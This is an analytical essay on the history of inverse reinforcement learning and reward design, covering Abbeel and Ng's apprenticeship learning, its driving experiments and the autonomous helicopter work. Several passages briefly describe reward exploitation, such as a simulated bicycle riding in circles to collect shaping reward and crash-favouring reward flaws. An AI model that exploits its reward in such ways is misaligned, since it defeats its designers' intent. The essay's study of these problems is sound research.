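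Obermayer and Muckler's calculations were inconclusive. They also ran into degeneracy, since even an unstable system is optimal under a suitable cost function. They dealt with this by considering only stable systems that met several other engineering requirements. Their report still combined curiosity about what people optimise with doubt that a designer can write down what she wants, two of the motives that Ng and Russell would give 35 years later.

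### Abbeel and Ng's argument from driving

Abbeel and Ng reversed the priorities of 1998, putting the difficulty of writing rewards ahead of the study of natural behaviour. The first takes up most of the second and third paragraphs of their introduction, while the second appears only in a footnote. They grant that a reward is often easier to specify than a policy, which is one reason the usual framework is so useful, but they believe that even the reward is "frequently difficult to specify manually".

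Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving. They list considerations from safe following distance to infrequent lane changes, and end with "and so on", so they do not claim the list is complete. They see the weights as the main difficulty, because a designer would have to state exactly how she wants to trade these considerations off. Although they can drive competently, they do not believe that they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well".

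Abbeel and Ng add in a footnote that a reward may still be easy to state in English. The "true" reward that people maximise when they drive is perhaps their "personal happiness", but the practical problem is to express happiness as a function of the states that a learning algorithm can use. This is a bigger problem than choosing weights, because a designer would first have to work out which measurable properties of traffic contribute to happiness. Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that this step has already been done.

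Abbeel and Ng add that, in practice, people often tweak the reward by hand until they get the behaviour they want. They cite the 1999 paper on reward shaping here, with only a "cf." Shaping with a potential, as in that paper, leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas an engineer who raises the collision penalty because the car keeps crashing is trying to change the policy. The tweaking that Abbeel and Ng describe could include either.

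Their evidence that this is a serious problem comes from conversations with engineers in industry and their own experience of applying reinforcement learning to several robots. They believe from this that, for many problems, the difficulty of writing rewards by hand is a "significant barrier" to wider use of reinforcement learning and optimal control. They do not say how many engineers they spoke to or how long the tweaking took, and they give no example of a reward that failed. Their testimony deserves some weight, particularly since Obermayer and Muckler had described much the same practice four decades earlier, but it does not measure the problem or identify its cause. An engineer may keep adjusting a reward because the weights are wrong, because a feature is missing, or because the learning algorithm has failed to find the best policy for a reward that was fine.

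Abbeel and Ng also argue that demonstration is the natural alternative. They say that people teaching a young adult to drive do not recite a reward function, because it is much easier to show how to drive. Other tasks are easier to describe than to demonstrate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee every morning at 8, which is much easier to say than to show by making coffee at that hour for several days while a machine watches.

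Even if demonstration is the best way to teach driving, a machine could simply copy what it sees. Abbeel and Ng mention a robot arm that Atkeson and Schaal trained in 1997 with a reward that penalised any departure from a demonstrated path. Following a fixed path would not work on a highway, where the traffic is different each time. Abbeel and Ng then appeal to an assumption they attribute to the whole field of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. If so, the reward is the natural thing to learn from an expert. This is close to Russell's argument about reuse, but applied to building a machine.

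Abbeel and Ng complicate their case a little in the footnote on natural behaviour. They note that in biomechanics and cognitive science, simple reward functions, usually constructed by hand, often suffice to explain complicated behaviour, such as the principle that primates move their limbs in a way that minimises jerk. Hand-written rewards could evidently work well when a single quantity accounted for most of what mattered, but Abbeel and Ng could not write down such a quantity for driving.

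Abbeel and Ng's introduction describes designers who cannot state their trade-offs and who adjust a reward until the behaviour looks right, but not a machine that exploits its reward by doing something the designer never wanted. It comes closest when it cites the 1999 paper, which does discuss such "bugs". The abstract of the 2000 paper does not mention reward exploitation either.

Abbeel and Ng restated their case in 2011 in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning. It again puts the difficulty of writing rewards first and uses driving as the example, with a similar list of considerations. The entry states as fact that engineers "often spend significant effort tweaking the reward function", whereas in 2004 Abbeel and Ng had presented this as a belief based on experience and conversations. Its reading list includes research on bee foraging, birdsong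 and learning to fly, but no title that suggests a study of how engineers write rewards or how long it takes them.

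## What did the simulated driving experiment show?

Abbeel and Ng tested their proposal on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program learned to imitate each style recognisably. Because the program got its weights from the demonstrations, the experiment is good evidence that a demonstration can settle a trade-off that a designer would otherwise have to put into numbers. It is weaker evidence that designers needed the help, because nobody tried a hand-written reward on the same task.

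### Why matching totals is enough

The method ignores individual actions. It reduces the demonstrations to the expert's feature expectations. If the expert provides m runs, the estimate is:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of run i. The program adds up each feature over a run, giving later steps less weight, and then averages over the runs. Real runs have to end, but discounting keeps the contribution of the omitted steps small. With γ = 0.9, cutting each run off after 29 steps changes no total by more than 0.5.

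These totals are sufficient because the value of a policy is the weighted sum w · μ(π), where μ(π) stands for its feature expectations. Suppose a learned policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for any weights w:

|w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε

The symbol ‖·‖₂ means ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of squares. The first inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, holds because a weighted sum of gaps is largest when the weights point in the same direction as the gaps, and it then equals the product of the two lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so their length is also at most 1. The assumption is not very restrictive, since shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes no decision.

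The bound holds for all permitted weights, so the learner can come within ε of the expert's value without learning the expert's weights. The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches the argument in this form. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same assumption gives a tighter bound. If the sizes of the weights add up to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap, so the loss cannot exceed that gap.

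### How the algorithm finds a matching policy

The program needs a model of the task (everything in the Markov decision process except the reward), the list of features and the expert's feature expectations. It then works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
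3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy under those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, a guess at the reward the expert is maximising. In symbols, the margin on each round is:

t = max over w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of minⱼ w · (μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾)

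where μ⁽ʲ⁾ belongs to the j-th policy on the list.

Suppose the expert in the earlier highway example waits behind the truck. Her totals are 5 for speed and 0 for short gaps, while overtaking gives 10 and 1. The car can now also stop on the road, which gives 0 and 0 if we ignore the traffic behind it. The program happens to start with overtaking.

| Round | Weight on speed | Weight on short gaps | Margin | Best policy under these weights |
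|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.981 | −0.196 | 5.10 | Stop on the road |
| 2 | 0.100 | −0.995 | 0.50 | Wait behind the truck |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | The search ends |

The program first infers that the expert dislikes speed, because its only evidence is that she drives slower than a car that overtakes. The best policy for someone who dislikes speed is to stop, but the expert does not stop. In the second round, the program therefore looks for weights that explain why she prefers waiting to both overtaking and stopping, and it finds a mild liking for speed and a strong dislike of short gaps. The best policy under those weights is to wait, which matches her behavior exactly.

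If her real weights were 1 and −6, the program has not found them, because its weights have a ratio of 1 to −10. Both sets make waiting the best choice.

Step 2 of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin version is a quadratic program, the same optimisation problem that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points by the widest gap. Their simpler projection version keeps a single point that blends the feature expectations of the earlier policies. It draws a line from this point to the newest policy's feature expectations, then moves the point to the place on the line nearest the expert's. The difference between the expert's feature expectations and the new point gives the next weights. In the highway example, the two versions produce the same weights, apart from their scale.

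### What the algorithm returns

The algorithm returns a list of policies. For any permitted weights, at least one policy on the list scores within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose. A person can examine the policies and pick one that drives acceptably. With a small extension to the algorithm, they need to examine at most k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features. Alternatively, the program can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, using probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

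A mixture can meet the guarantee without resembling the expert. Suppose the tolerance in the highway example had been 0.5. The margin in round 2 is just under that, so the search would have ended with only overtaking and stopping on the list. A mixture that chooses between them at nearly even odds never waits behind the truck, yet it averages 4.95 for speed and 0.495 for short gaps, which is within 0.5 of the expert's 5 and 0. If her weights are 1 and −6, scaled so their sizes add up to 1, her driving scores 0.71 and the mixture scores 0.28. The loss of 0.43 is within the bound but is more than half of her score.

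A smaller tolerance would have prevented this, but the underlying problem is general. Many policies may satisfy the 2004 method's matching condition, which *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a major disadvantage of the method.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

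rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". The number grows slightly faster than the number of features, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. The proof works by showing that each round shortens the distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion for as long as the distance exceeds ε.

Later research lowered the bound on the number of rounds. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, show that the projection version is a case of a general optimisation method from 1956, which removes the logarithm from the bound. They also add steps that reduce the share of bad policies from early rounds, so that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, extend the analysis to the case where step 4 finds a nearly optimal policy instead of the best one.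 The program then needs more rounds, but it still converges if the error in step 4 is smaller than ε². Some allowance for error is necessary in practice, and the driving experiment itself solved only a simplified version of the simulator in step 4.

The number of demonstrations is a bigger obstacle. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

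independent runs. The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the tolerance per time step. With 15 features, a tolerance of 0.05 per step and a probability of 95%, the formula asks for about 77,000 runs. The driving test used one for each style.

The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, but an ordinary task may need far fewer. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such bounds as generally loose. Their method estimates which rewards are likely given the expert's choices, instead of guarding against every possible reward. On a small grid with four features, its estimate of the worst plausible loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a single demonstration, so the driving results have to be judged by what the program did in the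 simulator.

Both theorems also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it is not, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in any state's reward when it is approximated with those features. Abbeel and Ng call this "graceful degradation", which is fair when the features are nearly adequate, but the guarantee can weaken greatly if they omit something important.

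### The gridworld test

Before using the driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng tried the method on a task where they knew the true reward. The learner moved around a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward of random size. The learner could try to move in four directions, but 30% of attempts failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region had its own feature, so the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features. The expert followed the best possible policy.

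They first gave the program the expert's exact feature expectations. The two versions approached the expert at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead.

They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the method with three kinds of direct imitation. One imitator copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen her act and moved at random everywhere else. The other two applied a single rule across each region. One took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random in the proportions she had used. The program that inferred a reward needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's score, far fewer than the imitators needed. It needed fewer still when the researchers told it which regions carried a reward. The imitators with one rule per region never reached the expert's score, because their rules were too crude to express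 her policy.

This result supports the claim that a reward can be a more compact description of a task than a policy. The program had to learn 64 weights, whereas an imitator that works cell by cell has to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells. But the set-up also favoured the program, which had the probability of every move and could compute the best policy exactly. The imitators made no use of these probabilities. Abbeel and Ng plotted the score of the best policy on the returned list, but someone without the true reward could not have been certain which policy that was.

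The test provides no evidence about whether rewards are hard to write, because Abbeel and Ng generated the reward themselves. A designer could have written it perfectly by copying the weights.

### Five ways to drive

In the driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than all the other traffic. Three of its five actions steer it into one of the three lanes, and the other two take it off the road to drive alongside the highway on the left or right. Sometimes it can avoid a collision only by leaving the road.

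The program measured 15 features. Five recorded whether the car was in the left, middle or right lane, or off the road to the left or right. The other ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to the nearest car length on a scale from −7 to +2, with 0 meaning a collision. This is a much smaller problem than the one in the paper's introduction, since none of the features measures pedestrians, speed or lane changes.

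The simulator ran at ten steps per second, so two minutes of driving gave 1,200 samples. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and a person then picked one of its policies by inspection. The table gives the share of time that the driver and the program each spent in collision, and the collision weight that produced the program's policy. The published values appear to be shares of time, since the five position features add up to 1 for each style.

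| Style | What the driver set out to do | Driver's collisions | Program's collisions | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane, the middle, the left and lastly off-road | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | Keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
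| Right lane nasty | Drive off-road on the right, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane | Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The weight on collisions is negative for both drivers who avoided other cars and positive for both who aimed at them. For the driver who ignored other cars, it is close to zero, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane. The car, the features and the algorithm were the same each time, so these differences came from the demonstrations. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because a program with a built-in idea of good driving could not have produced the nasty styles.

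However, the difficulty that Abbeel and Ng had described lies in choosing the sizes of a reward's weights. Their signs are easy to choose, since a designer who wanted a car to ram others would know at once to reward collisions.

### The "nice" driver in detail

Abbeel and Ng published values for six of the 15 features. For the nice style they are:

| Feature | Driver | Program | Difference | Weight |
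|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Off-road left | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | −0.0439 |
| Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 | −0.0421 | 0.0077 |
| Middle lane | 0.2033 | 0.2287 | 0.0254 | 0.0078 |
| Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0058 | 0.0318 |
| Off-road right | 0.0658 | 0.0764 | 0.0106 | −0.0035 |

The distance between the two columns of values (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is about 0.051. If the driver's true reward depends only on these six features, with weights whose absolute values add up to 1, then by the argument above the program's average reward per step is within 0.051 of the driver's. Brown and Niekum's version of the bound reduces this to 0.042, the largest of the six differences, which is for the left lane. Including the other nine features might increase the distance, and the driver's values are estimates from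 two minutes of driving.

A bound of 0.05 is very loose for rare and serious events. If the whole distance came from collisions, the program could spend one step in 20, or one every two seconds, hitting another car. The actual collision figure was 0.0001, much lower than the bound required. That is roughly one step in 10,000, or one for every 17 minutes of driving. The two-minute demonstration was too short to show whether the driver herself would have had a collision in 17 minutes.

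A large distance can also be harmless. For the nasty style, the distance over the same six features is about 0.19, mainly because the program spent less time in the middle lane than the driver did and more in the right. But the driver had no stated preference between lanes. The driver wanted to hit cars, and the program hit them more often than the driver did.

Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves, but that the values "generally make intuitive sense". For the nice style, the signs make sense, as does the clear preference for the right lane. Other values are odd. The driver supposedly preferred the middle lane to the left, yet the two lanes have almost equal weights. The penalty for leaving the road on the left is more than 12 times as large as for leaving it on the right, although the description of the style does not distinguish between them.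 The driver never went off on the left in those two minutes, so her driving doesn't show whether she disliked that side or just had no reason to use it.

The penalty for collisions is surprisingly small for a driver whose highest priority was avoiding them. One step in collision is penalized about as much as spending two steps (a fifth of a second) off the road on the right instead of in the right lane. The unpublished weights on short distances may also have discouraged the car from getting close to others, adding to the penalty for a crash. Still, reading these weights as the driver's values could be badly misleading. They were good enough to produce similar driving in this simulator, which is all the method guarantees.

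### Would a hand-written reward have done as well?

Abbeel and Ng could not score the learned policies against a true reward, because none existed. They report that the program could "qualitatively" mimic each style, and they published videos of the demonstrations and the learned driving. They did not write a reward by hand for any of the styles and optimise it in the same simulator, so the experiment does not show whether a designer would have struggled to find workable weights, as their introduction predicts. Each style is simple enough for them to describe in a sentence or two, so a designer might have succeeded after a few attempts.

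In 2007, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* observed that, under the 2004 algorithm's guarantee, the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". Syed and Schapire built their own driving simulator, modelled on the one from 2004, and measured speed, collisions and driving off-road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. The projection version of the 2004 algorithm reproduced this driving, with the same collision rate.

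Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the driver wanted. Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver meant to crash, so a program that copies it has succeeded. But the same behaviour is a mistake if the demonstrator is a bad driver trying not to crash. Feature expectations alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Syed and Schapire dealt with this by telling their program which direction was good for each feature: more speed, fewer collisions, less time off the road. Their algorithm then looks for the policy that compares best with the expert under the least favourable weights that fit those directions. After watching the bad driver, the program drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It did the same with no demonstrations at all. With three well-chosen features, knowing which direction was good for each was enough to produce safe driving, though it would not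 have been enough to reproduce a particular driver's preferences. When the demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, the program had fewer than half as many collisions as she did.

*Driving with Style* (2019) later compared learned driving rewards directly with expert-tuned and random ones. Even when learning began from random weights, the learned rewards improved the driving style on every stretch of road, and the resulting driving was closer on average to the recorded human driving than with the experts' rewards. When learning began from the experts' weights, the average distance from human driving hardly improved, though it varied less. These results are evidence that learned weights can match or beat tuned ones at imitating a driver. However, the learned rewards were trained to match human driving, so this comparison gives them an advantage that a measure of safety or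 comfort might not.

With the new method, engineers no longer had to adjust the weights until the behaviour looked right, but the 2004 test still relied on human judgment. People chose the 15 features, and at the end a person looked through the learned policies and picked one by eye. The paper does not describe how the rejected policies drove or how many of them would have been acceptable.

This matters for loopholes, because they would have been easiest to find in the rejected policies. Each of the 30 iterations optimised a provisional guess at the reward, and some of those guesses may have led to driving as strange as stopping on the road in the highway example. In that example, the next round corrected the mistake because stopping changed the total for speed, which was one of the features. If a policy had gone wrong in a way that left all 15 features unchanged, the algorithm would have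 counted it as a good match, and only the person inspecting it could have noticed.

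## Who wrote the reward for the autonomous helicopter?

In the driving simulator, a person could discard bad learned policies before they did any damage. In the same years, Ng and his collaborators were flying real helicopters, where one bad policy could wreck an aircraft worth about $70,000. People wrote most of the reward for these flights. Up to 2006 they set the weights by hand, and from 2008 demonstrations supplied one important part, the path the helicopter should follow.

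### Hovering

In 2003, a year before the driving experiment, *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, by Ng, Kim and colleagues, described a learned controller for a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter about 3.6 metres long. Fifty times a second, the controller set four controls: two that tilt the plane of the main rotor, one for the main rotor's thrust and one for the tail rotor's. A human pilot first flew the helicopter for several minutes, and the researchers used 339 seconds of this flight to build a simulator and another 140 to test it. They used the pilot's flying to learn how the aircraft responds to its controls, not to work out what the pilot was trying to achieve.

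They wrote the reward themselves. For a helicopter that should hover at the point (x\*, y\*, z\*) with heading ω\*, the part that depends on the state is:

R(s) = −[ α₁(x − x\*)² + α₂(y − y\*)² + α₃(z − z\*)² + α₄ẋ² + α₅ẏ² + α₆ż² + α₇(ω − ω\*)² ]

The letters with dots are velocities, and each α is a weight. The maximum reward is zero, which the helicopter earns by staying motionless at the right point and facing the right way. A similar sum penalises the squares of the four control inputs to encourage small actions and smooth control.

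Ng and colleagues chose the weights on the state so that all the terms would be roughly the same size. If position errors are usually about 1 metre and heading errors about 0.1 radians, for example, their squares are 1 and 0.01, so heading gets a weight 100 times as large. This rule puts metres and radians on a common scale without anyone having to decide how many metres of drift are as bad as a given error in heading. It probably suits hovering because the aims hardly conflict; a helicopter that stays at its point also has a speed near zero.

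A footnote adds a reward of −50,000 for crashing. The simulator predicted each next state from similar moments in the recorded flight, and when the calculation failed because a matrix could not be inverted, the program declared a crash, gave the penalty and stopped the simulation. Ng and colleagues do not explain the number, but a large penalty was necessary. Every other reward is zero or negative, so a helicopter that crashed without a penalty would avoid all later negative rewards. Knox and colleagues later found a related fault in driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked. Each simulated flight lasted 35 seconds, or 1,750 steps, so crashing at the start could give a higher total reward only if the rest of the flight would have averaged a penalty of more than about 29 per step. The crash penalty also made it harder to estimate which way to adjust the controller, because the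 reward changed abruptly between "crash" and "no crash".

The controller kept the helicopter stable on its first flight and flew more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha, so a hand-written reward was good enough to beat an expert at hovering, at least. Earlier attempts with other control methods had failed on this helicopter or a similar one, although Ng and colleagues warn against concluding much from those failures.

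### The target that kept moving away

Ng and colleagues then tried three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. In one, the helicopter flies backwards around a vertical triangle and stops to pirouette at two of the corners. The others are a circle flown with the nose always pointing at the centre, and a vertical rectangle with pirouettes halfway along its vertical sides.

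A standard way to fly a path is to take a controller that can hover and move its target slowly along the path. Ng and colleagues rejected the obvious reward for this, which was the hovering formula with the moving target in place of the fixed one. A helicopter following a moving target will almost certainly lag behind it, so this reward would penalize the helicopter at every step, even while it flew exactly along the path. A learner could reduce the penalty by flying more aggressively, at the risk of larger errors in other directions.

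Suppose the weights on position are all 1 and the path is a straight line. One helicopter stays exactly on the line, 1.5 metres behind the target. Another chases the target harder and is only 0.5 metres behind, but strays 1 metre to the side.

| Flight | Lag | Sideways error | Cost per step, measured from the moving target | Cost per step, measured from the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.5 m | 0 m | 2.25 | 0 |
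| Aggressive | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.25 | 1 |

The moving target makes the worse flight score higher. Ng and colleagues called the lag a fake "error" and removed it from the score by measuring the helicopter's distance from the path, as in the last column. At each moment the program estimates which part of the path the helicopter is following and penalises only the deviation from that part.

With this repair alone, a helicopter that stops anywhere on the line has no position error, so the position term does not penalise it for failing to finish the manoeuvre. The researchers therefore added a reward for progress. As the 1999 shaping theorem requires, this reward is based on a potential, which increases along the path. The helicopter cannot accumulate reward from it by flying back and forth, whereas the simulated bicycle had accumulated reward by riding in circles.

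Strictly, the theorem is awkward for this purpose, since it guarantees that if stopping were best without the potential, it would still be best with it. But the guarantee applies to rewards added up until the task ends or without limit, and a simulated flight is cut off after a fixed time. When the sum ends after T steps, the last potential term, γᵀΦ(s_T), has not yet shrunk to zero. With a potential of 1 per metre and a discount factor very close to 1, a flight that has covered 50 metres by then gains nearly 50 over one that has stayed at the start. The progress reward could therefore change which policy scored best, which was presumably the point of adding it. Ng and colleagues do not discuss this, but the potential still protected them against loops.

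Ng and colleagues also mention the need to avoid confusion about the helicopter's place on a path that loops back on itself. The triangle starts and ends at the same point, so a program that looked only for the nearest part of the path could count the helicopter as finished before it had moved.

The new reward also let the researchers move the target in whatever way produced the best flight. Under the rejected reward, changing how the target moved would have changed the goal. The helicopter responds faster vertically than horizontally, so it climbed too steeply on the sloping sides of the triangle. To compensate, the researchers delayed the target's vertical movement and let the learning algorithm choose the length of the delay.

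The resulting policy flew all three manoeuvres "fairly accurately". Ng and colleagues report no flight in which a helicopter chased the fake error; they seem to have spotted the problem by thinking about the formula. This is good evidence that careful designers can prevent a bad incentive. But this team was unusually well prepared, since one of them had helped prove the theorem they used, and they still needed several corrections to express "fly along this path".

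In 2004 Ng and a larger team kept a helicopter hovering upside down. The group's 2006 and 2008 papers mention this achievement but do not describe how the team chose the reward, so the hover is not evidence for either hand-writing rewards or learning them. The title of the paper on the inverted hover includes "reinforcement learning" but not "inverse reinforcement learning".

### What happened when they tried the inverse method

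By 2006 the group had an algorithm for learning weights from a demonstration, which Abbeel and Ng had tested on simulated driving. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues applied it to an aerobatic model helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They wanted the helicopter to flip forwards, roll sideways and fly "funnels", which are fast sideways circles with the tail or nose pointing at the centre.

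Abbeel and colleagues used a reward with 24 squared features. These measured errors relative to a target path, the size of the control inputs, the change in inputs between steps, and errors accumulated over time. The researchers considered it critical to find the right trade-off between these features, the problem Abbeel and Ng had raised in 2004. They recorded a pilot's flight and ran the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on it.

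The weights the algorithm produced along the way were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter". Abbeel and colleagues do not describe what the unsafe controllers did, so readers cannot tell whether any had exploited a loophole. The 2004 theory allows for such results because it guarantees nothing about the policies the algorithm tries before it reaches a good match. A simulated car can stop on the road harmlessly, as in the highway example, but equivalent behavior could be dangerous on a real aircraft.

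Abbeel and colleagues therefore went back to choosing the weights by hand, but used the pilot's flight as a guide. They found the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot, raised or lowered the weights on those features, and repeated the process, which took only a few rounds. They wrote that this followed "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the inverse algorithm.

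The pilot's demonstration showed the engineers which weights to change. An engineer tuning by eye may see that a flight looks bad without knowing which of the 24 weights is responsible. Comparing each feature's value with its value in the pilot's flight narrows the search, but the engineer still has to decide how far to move each weight and whether the result is safe to try.

Abbeel and colleagues give a simpler account in their conclusion, where they write that they used apprenticeship learning algorithms "to determine the reward function". Someone who read only that sentence would probably think the program had found the weights.

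### An hour on the flip

For the flip, Abbeel and colleagues chose the reward weights by hand, the kind of tweaking that Abbeel and Ng had complained about in 2004. It took them about an hour to get a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator. That is not long for a manoeuvre that no helicopter had performed autonomously before, but it excludes the time they had spent discovering which features the reward needed.

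The first version of the flip's reward got a trade-off wrong, and the first controller oscillated on the real helicopter. The pilot's flips did not oscillate, so the researchers increased the penalty for changing the controls between steps, which gave them their final controller. They used the same weights for the roll.

The reward included a penalty for changing the controls only because earlier controllers, designed without it, had switched rapidly between high and low inputs, which made the real helicopter unstable. The penalty worked well for the funnels but was a poor fit for flips and rolls, which need some fast changes. Abbeel and colleagues solved this by splitting the design into two phases. The program first planned the inputs for a perfect flight without disturbances. It then designed the controller that would fly the helicopter, with a penalty only for changes that were not in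 the plan.

The researchers added terms for accumulated error to deal with wind and inaccuracies in the model. Without the term for heading, the helicopter's heading in the funnels was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely. A similar term for position did not help, and giving it a large weight often made the controller unstable. The researchers could hardly have known which term would help without trying both.

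These terms compensate for differences between the simulator and the real aircraft, and for an optimiser that relies too heavily on the simulator. None of them describes what a spectator would want from a flip or a funnel. Engineers may therefore tune a reward for a long time even when they know exactly what they want to see. This complicates the idea of copying an expert's reward, because the pilot presumably wanted a smooth flip but had no need of a penalty chosen to suit someone else's simulator.

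The helicopter flew excellent funnels. Over twelve circuits with the tail pointing inwards, its typical error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading, a standard that expert pilots could keep up for one or two circuits at most. Its flips and rolls were reliable but less impressive, and the researchers later rated them novice-level.

### Learning the path

The target path that the researchers specified by hand in 2006 also caused a problem for flips and rolls. It was so far from anything the helicopter could fly that their optimisation method at first failed to find a stable controller. They got round this by starting with an imaginary helicopter that followed the path automatically and gradually making it more realistic.

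Two years later, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, inferred the path from an expert's flights instead. No single flight was perfect, but each had different faults. A plain average would not do, because the pilot flew the manoeuvre at a different pace each time and the averaged path might break the laws of physics. Coates and colleagues assumed that the pilot had one intended path in mind and that each recording showed it imperfectly:

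recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + random error

The program alternates between estimating the intended path and aligning each recording with that path in time. It also uses a rough model of the helicopter to keep the estimate close to what the aircraft can do.

The researchers still contributed by telling the program that flips and rolls should stay in one place, that loops should lie in a vertical plane, and that "hurricanes", a kind of fast backward funnel, should lie in a horizontal plane. They compared this to the advice a novice pilot gets. In their full 2010 account of the work, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng add that they typically recorded about ten demonstrations and picked the best five or so.

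The researchers still chose the form of the reward, which penalised departures from the learned path, from the learned control inputs and from the rate at which those inputs should change. In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues reported that a fairly wide range of rewards worked well, probably because the learned path was very close to one the helicopter could fly. This had often not been the case with paths specified by hand.

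A small calculation shows why that would be so. Suppose a flight can have an altitude error a and a sideways error b, and costs w₁a² + w₂b². If the helicopter can fly the path exactly, the best choice is a = b = 0 whatever the weights are, as long as both are positive. Now suppose the path is impossible and the two errors must add up to at least 1 metre. The best choice is then:

a = w₂/(w₁ + w₂) and b = w₁/(w₁ + w₂)

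Equal weights give altitude and sideways errors of half a metre each, while weights of 1 and 9 give an altitude error of 0.9 metres and a sideways error of 0.1 metres. The weights matter because the two errors cannot both be zero. Some of the tuning in 2006 may therefore have been needed only because the path was wrong.

The clearest failure of hand specification in this work came with the "tic-toc", a maneuver in which the helicopter hangs with its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Coates and colleagues repeatedly tried to fly it using a path they had written by hand, and failed every time. The learned path worked on the first attempt. In related work with the same group's helicopter, *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* (Tang, Singh and colleagues, 2010) described writing feasible paths by hand as "often exceedingly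 difficult".

This supports the claim that experts can demonstrate things that engineers cannot write down, but the difficulty differs from the trade-offs in Abbeel and Ng's driving argument. With the tic-toc, the researchers had more trouble with the physics than with their own preferences, because they knew what the manoeuvre should look like but could not work out a combination of pitch, thrust and movement that would produce it.

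Flips and rolls also improved when the helicopter followed learned paths. In the rolls, the spread in its position fell from about 4.6 metres to 2.3. Part of the gain may have come from the simulator, because Coates and colleagues had also replaced the single model of 2006 with more accurate ones fitted to each part of the path. They did not test the two changes separately. The helicopter went on to fly an airshow of manoeuvres in sequence, and the expert agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

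### How much of the reward came from the pilot?

Coates and colleagues distinguish their method from inverse reinforcement learning, which they say extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". In the 2010 account, the section on the same method is titled "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". Both descriptions are defensible, since the path is part of the reward formula, as the hovering point was in 2003, and learning the path therefore means learning part of the reward. The demonstrations did not determine the rest of the formula.

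| Flights | Target | Features and weights | Use of the pilot's flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering and competition manoeuvres, 2003 | Written by hand | Chosen by hand | Building the simulator |
| Flips, rolls and funnels, 2006 | Written by hand | Chosen by hand, with the pilot's flight as a guide | Building the simulator and adjusting the weights |
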